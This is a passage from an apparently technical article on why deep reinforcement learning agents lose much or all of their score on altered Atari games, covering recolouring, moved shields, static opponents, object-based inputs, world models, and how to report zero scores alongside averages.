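Random play scored about the same in both sets of colours, as expected, because recolouring doesn't change the rules. Every trained agent scored lower than random play on the recoloured game, and none of their intervals comes close to the interval for random play. PPO scored a quarter as much as random play.

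PPO also scored zero on Kangaroo without monkeys and coconuts, but so did random play. Relative to random play, 368 points in River Raid is worse than 0 points in Kangaroo. On the performance-change scale, the River Raid agent lost about 108% and the Kangaroo agent exactly 100%.

Raw scores can be misleading even when comparing variants of River Raid. In a variant that lets the player fire only in critical situations, such as when facing a bridge, DQN scored 757, above the random baseline of 520. IMPALA's score on the recoloured game was similar, at 721, but this was less than half the random baseline for that game. People improved from 2,407 to 13,223 with restricted firing, so the agents' low scores on that variant are still a failure, though a milder one.

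An agent has to keep doing something harmful to score worse than a random player. A random player steers left about as often as right and fires often, so the jet may survive long enough to hit a few targets. A policy that misreads the picture could steer the same way every time and crash all four jets within seconds. It might also never fire. Either habit would give a low score, and a record of the agent's actions would show which one caused it.

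The masking study tested three new colour sets, using agents trained for 40 million frames. These are its scores with sticky actions:

| Agent | Original | Colour set 2 | Colour set 3 | Colour set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9,423 | 245 | 260 | 6,350 |
| MDQN | 8,401 | 898 | 835 | 5,136 |
| PPO | 7,888 | 414 | 494 | 5,542 |

The agents lost between 30% and 40% of their scores with colour set 4, and about 90% or more with the other two sets. The loss may be smaller with set 4 because its shades of grey are closer to the original ones. Anyone with the software could check this by converting a frame from each version to grey and comparing them, without running an agent.

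Colour set 2 appears to be the one used in the larger comparison, because some object-based agents have identical scores and intervals on it in both papers. The two papers' PPO results can therefore be compared. With longer training, PPO's score on the original game doubled, from 7,888 to 16,186, but its score in the new colours stayed at about 400.

### Moving the shields in Space Invaders

In Space Invaders, the player moves a cannon along the bottom of the screen and shoots at rows of descending invaders, with three shields in between. Two variants move the shields to the right, one by a single pixel and the other by three. The screen is 160 pixels wide, so even the larger shift is less than 2% of its width. The table gives the performance change in brackets.

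| Player | Original | Moved by 1 pixel | Moved by 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4,173 | 1,314 (−70%) | 475 (−91%) |
| MDQN | 6,183 | 2,863 (−55%) | 820 (−89%) |
| i-DQN | 3,225 | 3,853 (+21%) | 1,037 (−70%) |
| IMPALA | 11,514 | 10,415 (−9%) | 8,252 (−29%) |
| PPO | 1,406 | 1,533 (+12%) | 1,158 (−19%) |
| Random play | 138 | 118 | 126 |
| Study participants | 238 | Not tested | 287 |
| Professional game testers | 1,669 | Not tested | Not tested |

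Space Invaders is the clearest case of a loss that grows with the size of the change. All five agents scored less when the shields were moved three pixels than when they were moved one, and DQN and MDQN lost more than half their scores with a shift of just one pixel. None of the agents fell to the level of random play.

IMPALA's drop to 8,252 could be chance, since its interval on the original game runs from 5,439 to 19,878. The gains for i-DQN and PPO at one pixel could also easily be chance. DQN's drop is too large to be chance, since its interval falls from 2,305–7,020 on the original game to 322–684 at three pixels.

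Moving a shield, unlike changing a colour, can affect the game itself, because shields block shots. An agent may have learned to fire from a few exact spots with a clear line past a shield's edge. Moving the shield by one pixel could block some of those shots, and moving it by three could block most of them. The change would hardly affect people or random play, since neither depends on those exact spots.

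The agent may instead use the shields as landmarks to locate its cannon. To separate the two explanations, researchers could shift the shields in the image the agent receives but not in the game itself. A large drop in score would have to come from what the agent sees, because shots would travel as before.

As in River Raid, longer training raised the score on the original game but gave no visible advantage after a small change. MDQN scored 2,163 on the original in the masking study and, with longer training, 6,183 in the larger comparison. With the shields three pixels to the right, the two versions scored 812 and 820, though the intervals are wide.

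### Replacing the picture with objects

If a change of shade confuses a network, an obvious remedy is to remove the shades. The masking study does this in several ways. Software first draws a box around each object and blanks out everything else. The agent then receives one of four pictures:

- Object masks keep the pixels inside each box.
- Binary masks fill every box with white.
- Class masks give each type of object its own shade.
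- Planes put each type of object in a separate black-and-white layer.

The researchers trained PPO on each of these for 40 million frames. The larger comparison includes the same results and adds two agents that read a list of objects. Each pair of numbers in the table shows the scores before and after recolouring.

| Input | Breakout, paddle and ball red | Boxing, red player | River Raid, new colours |
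|---|---|---|---|
| Full picture (PPO) | 391 → 4 | 99 → −1 | 16,186 → 368 |
| Object masks | 216 → 99 | 94 → 80 | 7,948 → 7,638 |
| Binary masks | 259 → 256 | 96 → 96 | 7,958 → 7,850 |
| Class masks | 222 → 216 | 94 → 95 | 7,803 → 7,867 |
| Planes | 371 → 390 | 97 → 96 | 7,990 → 8,042 |
| List of objects, neural network | 38 → 38 | 87 → 87 | 2,175 → 2,175 |
| List of objects, decision trees (SCoBots) | 21 → 21 | 51 → 51 | 2,230 → 2,230 |

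Agents that can't see an object's shade lost almost none of their score. Object masks, which keep the shade, were the only object-based input with a clear loss, about half the score in Breakout. This is good evidence that the shade itself causes much of the drop in scores.

This robustness to colour changes is weaker evidence that these agents understand the games better. A ball's binary mask is the same whatever the ball's colour, so the agent receives the same input as before and plays the same way. The robustness comes from the software that finds the objects. In these experiments that software was built for Atari games, and it evidently kept finding the objects after their colours changed. A detector that had to recognise objects from the picture might lose track of a recoloured ball, just as PPO seems to.

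*SegDAC* (2025) addresses that harder problem outside Atari. It uses a pretrained vision model to find objects that match a text description, then trains the agent on those objects. Under the most severe visual changes, it improved on earlier methods by 88%, so a detector can evidently help without being built for a particular game.

Masks also remove things an agent may need. In River Raid, they blank out the river. Because the river has the same course in every game, the masked agents can memorise it, and with the same amount of training they play about as well as PPO does with the full picture. But in the masking study, straightening the river reduced the scores of all four masked agents from about 7,900 points to between 2,700 and 2,910. PPO with the full picture scored 8,104, slightly more than before, and DQN rose from 9,423 to 12,373.

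In Boxing, binary masks turn both boxers into white boxes, so the agent has to work out which one it controls from their positions and movements. It scored 96 with a red boxer but −65 when the boxers swapped positions, far worse than any pixel-based agent. It may have been mistaking its opponent for itself, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the object-mask agent scored −53 even though it could still tell the boxers apart.

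According to the masking study, masks protect agents from visual changes but not from changes to how the game works. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2026) returned to the subject in *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, published in Transactions on Machine Learning Research.

Masks and most object lists still tie a policy to fixed places on the screen. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by trimming part of the empty border, which shifts the whole picture without changing the objects' relative positions. Across ten Atari games, PPO playing from pixels lost 88% of its score. A network's filters can detect a paddle anywhere, but the later layers have separate weights for each location, so a shifted paddle reaches weights learned for another location.

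Agents that read a list of objects' positions on the screen lost 44% or 50%, depending on the type of network. When Derstroff and colleagues listed each object's position relative to the player instead, the losses fell to 5% and about 1%. The researchers attribute these remaining losses to randomness in the tests, because if an object is at *p*, the player is at *q* and the picture shifts by *b*, the relative position is still (*p* + *b*) − (*q* + *b*) = *p* − *q*.

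Relative positions wouldn't give the same protection in Space Invaders, because the alteration moves the shields but not the cannon and so changes the distance between them. The agent would still have to learn how much a shift of one or three pixels matters.

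## Why some changes cause total failure and others a partial loss

Most agents lose only part of their score when the shields in Space Invaders are moved, but several agents cannot cross the road at all when the cars in Freeway are parked. Four causes could explain the difference. The agent's source of points may be gone, the remaining points may require a long sequence of steps, the agent may get stuck or drift off course, or it may misread the screen. Several causes can affect the same agent at once.

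The table compares the main cases using PPO, the only agent that researchers tested on all of them.

| Altered game (year of study) | What still earns points | Random play | Can PPO learn it from scratch? | PPO trained on the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donkey Kong, no barrels (2024) | Reaching the top | 0 | No | 3,480 → 0 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts (2024) | Fruit, reaching the joey | 0 | No | 1,838 → 0 |
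| Seaquest, no enemies (2025) | Surfacing with six divers | 0 | Not within 10 million steps | 1,836 → 0 |
| Bank Heist, two police cars (2025) | Robbing banks | 0, with a few successes | Not tested | 1,062 → 0 |
| Frostbite, still ice, later layout (2025) | Landing on floes, fish | 7.5 | Not tested | 301 → 9 |
| Freeway, cars stopped in a tunnel (2025) | Crossing the road | 0.5 | C51 can, on a similar version | 31 → 7.6 |
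| Breakout, red paddle and ball (2025) | Everything | 1 | Not tested | 391 → 4 |
| River Raid, new colours (2025) | Everything | 1,476 | Not tested | 16,186 → 368 |
| Pong, static opponent (2024) | Everything | −20.1 | Yes | 16.0 → −12.6 |
| Boxing, one arm disabled (2024) | Punches with the other arm | −10.8 | Yes | 90.9 → 1.9 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze (2024) | Everything | 135 | Yes | 2,312 → 456 |
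| Freeway, aligned cars (2024) | Crossing the road | 0 | Yes | 31.4 → 20.4 |
| Space Invaders, no shields (2024) | Everything | 109 | Yes | 724 → 496 |
| Frostbite, still ice, earlier layout (2024) | Landing on floes, fish | 59 | Yes | 313 → 265 |

In the 2024 study, PPO agents trained on the original game scored zero on two of the nine variants, Donkey Kong and Kangaroo. PPO also failed to learn these two when it trained on them from scratch. On the other seven, PPO learned to score from scratch, and the agents trained on the original game stayed above random play. So the zeros appeared where points were hard for any PPO agent to find, whether or not it had trained on the original game.

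Freeway with stopped cars is an exception to this pattern. C51 can learn to cross a road with stopped cars, but a C51 agent trained on normal traffic scored zero on the tunnel variant. A zero score from random play doesn't reliably predict total failure either, because random play also scores zero with aligned cars, where PPO kept about two-thirds of its score.

### The source of points is gone

A game's score is a sum over the kinds of event that it rewards:

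score = n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + n₃v₃ + …

Here n is how often an event happens in an episode and v is how many points it is worth. Removing the monkeys from Kangaroo sets n to zero for punches. If the agent otherwise behaves as before, it loses the share of its points that came from punching. An agent that earned 70% of its points from punching keeps 30% of its score, and one that earned all of them from punching scores zero.

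The formula can also separate points that are no longer available from points the agent loses by playing worse. Suppose an agent in Seaquest earns 7,000 points by shooting and 3,000 by rescuing divers. Without enemies, it should still earn about 3,000, or more if its submarines last longer. If it earns only 500, it has stopped doing something it used to do, and the 2,500-point shortfall measures the lost skill.

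Donkey Kong, Kangaroo and Seaquest fit this explanation, but without event counts nobody can yet compare the prediction with the result.

Losing a source of points doesn't always produce a zero. Blüml and colleagues report that in River Raid with restricted firing, the player can still earn points by dodging and passing enemies. PPO's score fell from 16,186 to 933, while random play scored 520. After subtracting the random-play score from both, PPO lost 97% of its score, almost as much as in Kangaroo, but River Raid gives some points even to random play.

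Missing points can't explain the results in Bank Heist or Freeway, where the agents could still score in their usual ways. By contrast, some agents scored higher on a variant of Star Gunner, a space shooter. Judging by its name, the variant makes the flying enemies stand still, which leaves the agent plenty to shoot. DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031 and IMPALA's from 166,881 to 878,106, although PPO's fell from 29,288 to 4,244. Some agents can evidently benefit from an easier game when their usual behaviour still earns points.

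### Points come only after a chain of steps

Reaching the joey in Kangaroo takes several successful moves in a row. If each move succeeds with probability p, and the moves are independent, the agent completes n moves in a row with probability pⁿ. The table shows this calculation for a hypothetical sequence of eight moves that earns points only at the end.

| Success at each step | Chance of finishing | Chance that 30 attempts all fail | Average steps completed |
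|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 66% | Practically none | 6.4 |
| 0.8 | 17% | 0.4% | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.7% | 60% | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.07% | 98% | 0.7 |

Suppose an agent must complete eight steps in a row, and a failed step ends the attempt. If a change to the game lowers the agent's chance of success at each step from 0.95 to 0.6, the average number of completed steps falls by a factor of about four, but the chance of completing all eight falls by a factor of about 40. The same change can therefore cause a partial loss in a game that gives points for each step and a score of zero in a game that gives points only for finishing. In the second kind of game, the agent would score zero in all of 30 episodes about 60% of the time if each episode allowed one attempt, and about 22% of the time if each allowed three.

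The IQM makes the drop look even steeper. An agent that succeeds at each step with probability 0.8 finishes one attempt in six, but its IQM over 30 episodes would be zero 88% of the time, because the IQM discards the seven best episodes.

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo made a similar argument about language models in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*. Some abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that much of this came from the scoring method, which counted an answer only if every digit was right. When they gave credit for partly correct answers, the same models' scores rose smoothly with size. Donkey Kong without barrels also has all-or-nothing scoring, since an agent gets no points for climbing partway.

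The comparison has a limit, though, because Schaeffer and colleagues could score the partial answers, whereas nobody recorded how far the Atari agents climbed.

A long chain best explains the failure of PPO agents trained on these variants from the start. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in ordinary Freeway, where some agents never completed a first crossing and so never received a reward. At the other extreme, Ms. Pac-Man awards points for each dot, and dots fill the maze, so an agent lost in a new maze still collects some.

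But the chain alone can't explain why agents that scored well in the original game scored zero in the altered one. Removing barrels or monkeys should make each step of the climb easier and so raise the chance of finishing. Either the agents had never learned the climb, or the change disrupted their behaviour in some other way and the chain magnified the effect.

The assumption of independent attempts is also doubtful, because a fixed policy may fail in the same way every time.

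### The agent gets stuck or drifts off course

A stuck agent may be able to perform every step and still score nothing because it keeps choosing the same wrong action. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) explains why ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this.

One experiment turned an image-labelling task into a game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses what it is. A correct guess ends the episode, while a wrong one loses a point and leaves the same picture on the screen. A perfect player would name the right label immediately, so training rewards a policy that always gives one answer to each picture. On a new picture, the trained DQN agent either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess.

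Ghosh and colleagues compared this agent with two variants that behaved identically on the training pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other worked through the remaining labels in order of likelihood. Both did better on new pictures because they didn't keep repeating an answer that had failed, although neither was better at recognising clothes.

The picture contains everything needed to label it, but an agent with limited training can't be sure which label is right. Ghosh and colleagues show that this uncertainty has the same effect as hiding part of the game's state. The best response is usually to remember what has failed and try something else. An agent without memory should instead choose randomly, giving each label a probability proportional to the square root of the estimated chance that the label is right.

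For example, suppose an agent is 90% sure a picture shows a shirt and 10% sure it shows a coat. The square roots of these probabilities are in a ratio of three to one, so it should guess "shirt" 75% of the time and "coat" 25%. It will then need an average of 0.9 ÷ 0.75 + 0.1 ÷ 0.25 = 1.6 guesses. An agent with memory needs only 1.1, because it switches after one mistake. An agent that always guesses "shirt" is right on the first guess 90% of the time and otherwise never finishes.

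In Freeway, a chicken that keeps waiting beside a parked car may be repeating a failed answer in the same way.

Randomness helps only if the agent uses it in the right places. The best policy may wander at random in an unfamiliar maze, but it should go straight to the exit in a familiar one. The usual training bonus for varied actions doesn't depend on how familiar the maze is. Ghosh and colleagues prove that policies trained with such a bonus can still do arbitrarily badly compared with the best possible policy.

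The LEEP method trains four policies on overlapping samples of game levels and combines them, keeping an action available if any one of the four gives it a high probability. On Procgen, a set of games with computer-generated levels, LEEP outperformed PPO on new levels in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, PPO's score on new levels fell during training and ended below that of the untrained policy. Training can therefore leave an agent worse than random play on new levels, and the same happened when River Raid's colours changed.

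Even an agent that doesn't freeze may drift into situations it never met in training, where its next choice is more likely to be wrong. Researchers call this compounding errors. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going off course at each decision and can't recover. Over the 2,000 decisions in a game of Freeway, it has an 86% chance of going off course, and on average it spends 57% of the game off course. If it instead has a 1 in 50 chance of recovering at each decision, that average falls below 5%.

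The same error rate can cause a small or large loss of score, depending on whether the game lets the agent recover. Moving traffic, a new ball or a new life can return the agent to a familiar situation, though a new life helps less if the agent makes the same mistake again within seconds.

The evidence that Atari agents get stuck is still indirect, because the Atari studies published scores but not the agents' movements. Ghosh and colleagues tested new pictures and levels of the same general kind as those in training, but an altered Atari game can differ more than that from the original.

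### The agent misreads the screen

An agent can also fail because it no longer recognises something it needs to see. Most pixel-based agents apparently failed this way with the red ball in Breakout.

How much of its score an agent loses depends on how often it must recognise the altered object. In Breakout, it must find the ball on every return. In Freeway with black cars, it may misjudge some gaps but still cross through others. Training on the altered game should fix this kind of recognition failure, and it did with the black cars.

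Misreading the screen is a poor explanation for the zeros in Kangaroo and Seaquest, because agents that see only plain shapes scored zero there too. Monkeys also come and go in the original Kangaroo, so the agents had presumably seen screens without monkeys, but a whole game without them was new.

Visual errors can lead to other problems, though. If the agent mistakes a parked car for an approaching one, it loses the whole game only because it keeps waiting. The misreading and the waiting both explain the loss, and correcting either might restore much of the score.

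### Pong with a static opponent

A change can remove a cue while leaving points available, as in Pong with a static opponent. The opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so its height is a good indication of the ball's height. In the variant, the paddle stands still while the ball travels towards the agent, so an agent that relies on the paddle's height moves to the wrong place.

The rules and points stay the same. The first side to reach 21 wins, and the final score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21. Blüml and colleagues report these IQMs, from which the last column follows:

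| Player | Original | Static opponent | Performance change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −70% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | −93% |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 | −89% |
| Objects' own pixels, no background | 18 | 12 | −16% |
| Objects as plain shapes | 19 | 12 | −18% |
| Random play | −20.6 | −20.6 | – |
| Study participants | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% |
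| Professional game testers | 14.6 | Not tested | – |

PPO went from winning normal Pong about 21–3 to losing the variant about 21–6. This is a severe drop, but the agent still won several points per game, while random play won almost none. PPO's score on the variant was about the same as ordinary participants' score on normal Pong.

In the 2024 study, PPO agents trained on the Pong variant from the start scored 18.1, slightly more than PPO scored on normal Pong. So PPO can learn the variant, and it finds points often enough to do so. The agents trained on normal Pong had learned something that stopped working in the variant. Their result is therefore much better evidence of a failure to adapt than the zeros in Donkey Kong or Kangaroo.

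An earlier experiment supports the idea that the cue is the opponent's paddle. When researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved, trained agents could no longer catch the ball. Importance maps, which show the parts of a picture that most affect an agent's choice, had not revealed the problem because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of an agent that understood the game.

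IMPALA may have lost nothing, since its intervals on the original (7 to 11) and the variant (1 to 10) overlap. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its parallel training and smoother policy updates may explain its performance on altered games. Alternatively, IMPALA may never have relied much on the paddle. It scored only half as much as PPO on normal Pong, so it may not have learned the trick that made the other agents so strong.

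The two object-based agents also kept most of their score, although they can still see the opponent's paddle. Shorter training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. These agents trained for a fifth as long as the others, so they may have had less time to refine the shortcut, but the 2024 PPO agents reportedly trained for even less time and their score still fell from 16.0 to −12.6.

### How often agents lose nearly everything

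Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues ran zero-shot tests of PPO on 15 games in JAXtari. They trained the agents for 10 million steps and tested each of three training runs ten times on every modification. Performance fell on most modifications and rarely improved. On several games, replacing an object's image was enough to make an agent that plays from pixels fail, even though the game worked as before.

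The paper describes the drops as "consistent collapses" but gives the overall figures only in plots, and its text doesn't state how many changes led to near-total loss. The word "collapse" doesn't indicate this either, because the paper defines it as any drop in performance, including a loss of 5%.

They also plot the size of each change regardless of direction, and note that it stays well above zero. On that scale, doubling a score counts as much as losing all of it. Even random variation between episodes would give a value above zero, so this measure can't show how often agents collapsed.

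The modifications differ greatly. In Gravitar, one removes gravity and another makes the ship burn fuel five times as fast. Others penalise the agent for shooting or turn the screen grey. An average over all of these is a poor measure of how agents cope with easier games.

The test settings may also make it harder for agents to get unstuck. The agents always chose their highest-rated action, and the games had no sticky actions. Idle moves varied the start of each episode, but if an agent later got stuck on an unchanging screen, there was no randomness to make it act differently.

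The 2025 study lists both PPO's scores and random baselines for 30 of its 32 variants. If a performance change of −95% or worse counts as a near-total loss, a rough count shows that PPO had a near-total loss on 12 of these variants, a smaller loss on 13 and an improvement on five. IMPALA had a near-total loss on seven.

Zeros are a small part of the problem. PPO scored exactly zero on only three of those 12 variants, one each in Kangaroo, Seaquest and Bank Heist. The other nine include all three altered mazes in Ms. Pac-Man, where PPO lost about 98% of its score but still earned more than 300 points.

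Raw scores can be misleading. In Bowling, PPO's score rose from 67 to 80 when researchers moved the pins, but random play scored 90 on that variant. The published random score for normal Bowling, 63, looks like a copying error because it has the same interval as PPO's score on another variant. The count above therefore uses an earlier published figure of 23. This changes the result on the variant that moves the player from a gain of about 900% to a loss of about 12%.

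The count leaves out James Bond and Fishing Derby, which have no published random baselines. In Fishing Derby, two anglers compete, and the first to 99 points wins. One variant keeps half the fish on each side of the lake. PPO's score fell from 41 to −98, so if the score is the difference between the two anglers' points, PPO caught almost nothing, which is as complete a failure as any of the zeros. But IMPALA's score fell only from 34 to 27, so the variant left enough fish to catch.

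### Whether shortcuts explain the losses

The argument that agents fail on easier games because they rely on shortcuts is strongest for Pong. Researchers changed a specific cue while leaving the scoring unchanged, and most agents' scores fell sharply. PPO could also learn the altered game, so difficulty is an unlikely explanation.

The case for a misleading cue is much weaker in Donkey Kong, Kangaroo and Seaquest, where a zero may instead reflect a gap in what the agent learned.

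In Freeway, the agent may have waited for nearby cars to pass, a rule that is sensible in moving traffic but doesn't work in the altered game. The zero shows that the rule is too narrow, though the agent was still paying attention to the cars, as a good player should.

An example from Ghosh and colleagues illustrates this objection. A robot has to find the otters in a series of zoos. It can read a map that shows exactly where they are, or look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time. In the training zoos, the robot learns to read every map perfectly, so training favours the map. In new zoos, it misreads some maps and would do better to look through the windows. Relying on the map causes failure even though the map is accurate.

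So a drop in score doesn't by itself prove that an agent used the wrong evidence, even if people find the altered game easier. A road where nothing moves can be easy for a person but completely unfamiliar to a policy trained in traffic. Blüml and colleagues acknowledge that their variants have no standard scale of difficulty, which can make it hard to judge how much a given drop matters.

A better test of a suspected shortcut is to make the cue misleading. If a Pong agent follows the opponent's paddle, moving that paddle to the top of the screen should draw the agent upwards even when the ball is at the bottom. An agent that is merely disrupted by the change has no particular reason to move up. HackAtari can already control the opponent's paddle, and JAXtari has an option that makes the opponent move at random. Recording where the agent moves would give stronger evidence than another total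 score.

"Shortcut" is still a useful description of some failures, particularly in Pong, but it is less useful as an explanation for all of them. The word can refer to a visual cue, a memorised route or a habit that scores points, and each would need a different remedy.

### Other kinds of agent

The agents in these tests mostly react to the current screen. An agent with a world model, a network that predicts what happens next in the game, might cope better. If it had learned how barrels, ladders and cars work, it could in principle plan around a change.

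Lu and colleagues give a reason for caution. They reproduced five world-model agents in ordinary Pong, froze each agent's world model, and trained a new policy inside it. Each new policy first played the real game in its final test.

| Agent | Original policy in real Pong | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
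| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

The predicted games contained obvious errors, such as balls that vanished or reversed direction in mid-air, but four of the five agents played real Pong very well. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model that predicts a game may need to be accurate only near the situations its agent currently visits, because new experience keeps correcting the model during training. Their follow-up tests only partly supported this idea.

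These results show that a high score is weak evidence of a reliable model of the game. The problem extended beyond Pong. For the four agents tested on 26 Atari games, policies trained in the frozen models did worse on 22 to 26 of them, depending on the agent. The results don't show how world-model agents would handle Pong with a static opponent, because Lu and colleagues used the unaltered game and trained each agent only once.

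Lu and colleagues gave small objects more weight in training by adding a penalty for errors in the part of the picture that contains the ball. In a separate comparison, where policies learned directly from the predicted pictures, the penalty raised the scores of four of the five models by 5.8 to 12.0 points. The best policy still averaged −1.0, so poor prediction of the ball was only part of the problem.

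Agents built on large pretrained models might avoid some of the zeros because they could recognise a ladder, or guess that a parent should rescue a child, without first earning points for it. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues propose using JAXtari to test both models that choose actions from screen images and models that write code to play, but they report no such tests.

The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a related test, ARC-AGI-3, which puts models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 into unfamiliar games without instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal by playing. This is closer than ordinary Atari training to what Donkey Kong without barrels requires, but it doesn't test whether a skill learned in one version of a game still works after the game is changed. Luo and colleagues likewise treat strong play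 in one game and transfer to another as separate achievements.

Training on many variants is another option. JAXtari can change colours, objects and rules during training, which would make it harder for an agent to rely on any one cue. Tests would still need to include types of change the agent had never seen, because an agent trained on 20 colour schemes might cope well with a 21st and still freeze when the cars stop.

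### Checks that separate the causes

A few more measurements would usually narrow down why an agent scored zero. The table lists the results we would expect from each cause acting alone.

| Check | Source of points gone | Long chain of steps | Stuck | Misreads the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play on the variant | Often scores less than before | Scores close to zero | May outscore the agent | Scores about the same as before |
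| Training on the variant from the start | Works if other points are easy to find | Usually fails | Usually works | Usually works |
| Progress, such as the highest floor reached | No further than on the original | Often partway to the goal | Stops repeatedly in the same place | Worse from early in the episode |
| Starting closer to the goal | Helps only if the agent knows what to do there | Success rises as the distance shrinks | Helps if the start is past the obstacle | Helps little |
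| Adding random actions | Little effect | Little effect, or some harm | May free the agent | Little effect |

The random baseline should come first because it requires no training. It doesn't show what a skilled player could achieve, so a score from a human or scripted player is useful alongside it.

Progress measures are also easy to record, since the software already tracks where the player is. Episode length helps too, and JAXtari's experiment scripts record it.

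Starting an agent closer to the goal can reveal skill that doesn't show up in its normal score. If an agent succeeds at each step with probability 0.6, it should finish 1.7% of the time from the normal start eight steps away, 13% from four steps away and 60% from one. In 30 episodes, it would succeed perhaps once or not at all from the normal start, about four times from halfway and about 18 times from the last step. An agent that still scores zero from the last step probably hasn't learned what to do there. Researchers should also try the later start on the original game, in case the agent fails because the position is unfamiliar.

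Random actions can disrupt good play, so they also need to be tested on the original game. If replacing 5% of an agent's actions with random ones lowers its score on the original game but raises it on the variant, the agent was probably stuck on the variant. If the variant score stays at zero, the agent could still be stuck, because escaping may take a long sequence of different actions that occasional random moves won't supply.

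Training new agents from scratch takes more compute than any other check, but it is feasible. Blüml and colleagues report that training one PPO agent took about four to six hours and all their training took 500 to 700 hours of GPU time. Training three new agents on each of their 32 variants would take roughly 380 to 580 hours, about as much as all that training. In JAXtari, PPO agents that play from pixels complete 100 million steps in 32 minutes on average, so researchers could run the same check there in a small fraction of the time.

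## How to report zeros beside average scores

Readers can look for the cause of a zero only if the published results show it. Researchers usually report results for altered games as an average score with an interval, and they often convert that average into a performance change, then average the changes across games. Each of these steps can hide a complete failure.

### Averages over episodes

Suppose an agent plays 30 episodes of a variant, scoring 1,000 in seven and 0 in the other 23. Its mean score is 233, which it never got in any episode. Its interquartile mean (IQM) is 0, because the IQM drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores, and all seven successes are in the top quarter.

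The IQM can exclude failures as easily as successes. If the agent scores 1,000 in 23 episodes and 0 in the other seven, its IQM is 1,000. The table compares four invented agents.

| Scores in 30 episodes | Mean | IQM | Average of the worst three | Episodes at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 7 at 1,000 and 23 at 0 | 233 | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| 23 at 1,000 and 7 at 0 | 767 | 1,000 | 0 | 7 |
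| 30 at 767 | 767 | 767 | 767 | 0 |

The last two agents have the same mean, and the first two have the same IQM. Only the number of zeros is different for each of the four. That number can't replace an average, though, because an agent that scores 10 every time also has no zeros.

Blüml and colleagues chose the IQM to describe typical play, and it does that well. But when an agent nearly always fails on a variant, its few high scores are the best evidence that it can still earn points there.

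### Averages over games

A single large gain can offset many collapses in a mean. IMPALA's score on Asterix rose from 3,543 on the original to 240,218 on the variant that replaces the hero with Obelix. After subtracting random play, its margin rose from about 3,324 to 238,156, a performance change of +7,064%. A complete collapse usually counts as about −100%, so averaging this result with 70 complete collapses would still give a mean of +0.9%.

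The effect is large in the real data too. On the 15 variants that people also played, IMPALA's mean performance change is about +400%, although its margin over random play shrank on 12 of them. Without Asterix, the mean is about −80%. (Both figures use the earlier published random score for Bowling, as the count in the previous section did.)

The IQM of the same 15 results is about −75%, which describes IMPALA's performance much better. But when researchers average over games, the IQM can hide zeros. Suppose an agent keeps 100% of its score on 16 of 20 games and scores zero on the other four. The IQM drops the five lowest results, including all four zeros, so it is 100%. A fifth zero would make no difference, and a sixth would lower the IQM only to 90%.

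Blüml and colleagues also average the variants of each game before they combine games, so that a game with four variants doesn't count for more than a game with one. But this can hide a zero before they calculate the IQM. C51 scored 18, 34, 0 and 22 on the four Freeway variants. The average is 18.5 crossings, a little over 60% of what professional testers scored on the original game, and readers can't tell from it that C51 never crossed the road on one of the variants.

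Reporting the number of zeros beside the average fixes all of these problems in a few words. For IMPALA, the report would give "an IQM of −75%, with a score of zero on four of 15 variants."

### What −100% means

A performance change of −100% means that the agent did no better than random play on the variant. This corresponds to a score of 0 in Kangaroo without monkeys and coconuts, but about 2,063 points in the Asterix variant.

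A score of zero can also produce different percentages. If IMPALA had scored 0 on the Asterix variant, its performance change would have been −162%. On still ice in Frostbite, where random play scores 7.5, IMPALA's zero becomes −104% and i-DQN's becomes −100.1%. i-DQN's percentage is closer to −100% only because the formula divides by each agent's margin on the original game, and i-DQN's margin was nearly 30 times as large as IMPALA's.

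The percentage also doesn't show how much the agent could have lost, so readers need the two raw scores and the two random baselines beside it.

### How much 30 zeros can show

If all 30 episodes scored zero, every random sample drawn from them also contains only zeros, so the resampled interval is 0 to 0. The interval would be the same after three episodes or 3,000, so its width doesn't show how certain the result is.

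A more useful calculation is how often the agent could really score without making 30 zeros in a row surprising. If its chance of scoring in an episode is p, and the episodes are independent, the chance of 30 zeros is (1 − p)³⁰. This equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

If an agent scores zero in all 30 attempts, we can say with 95% confidence that its chance of scoring on any one attempt is at most 9.5%. A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of attempts, which gives 10% here.

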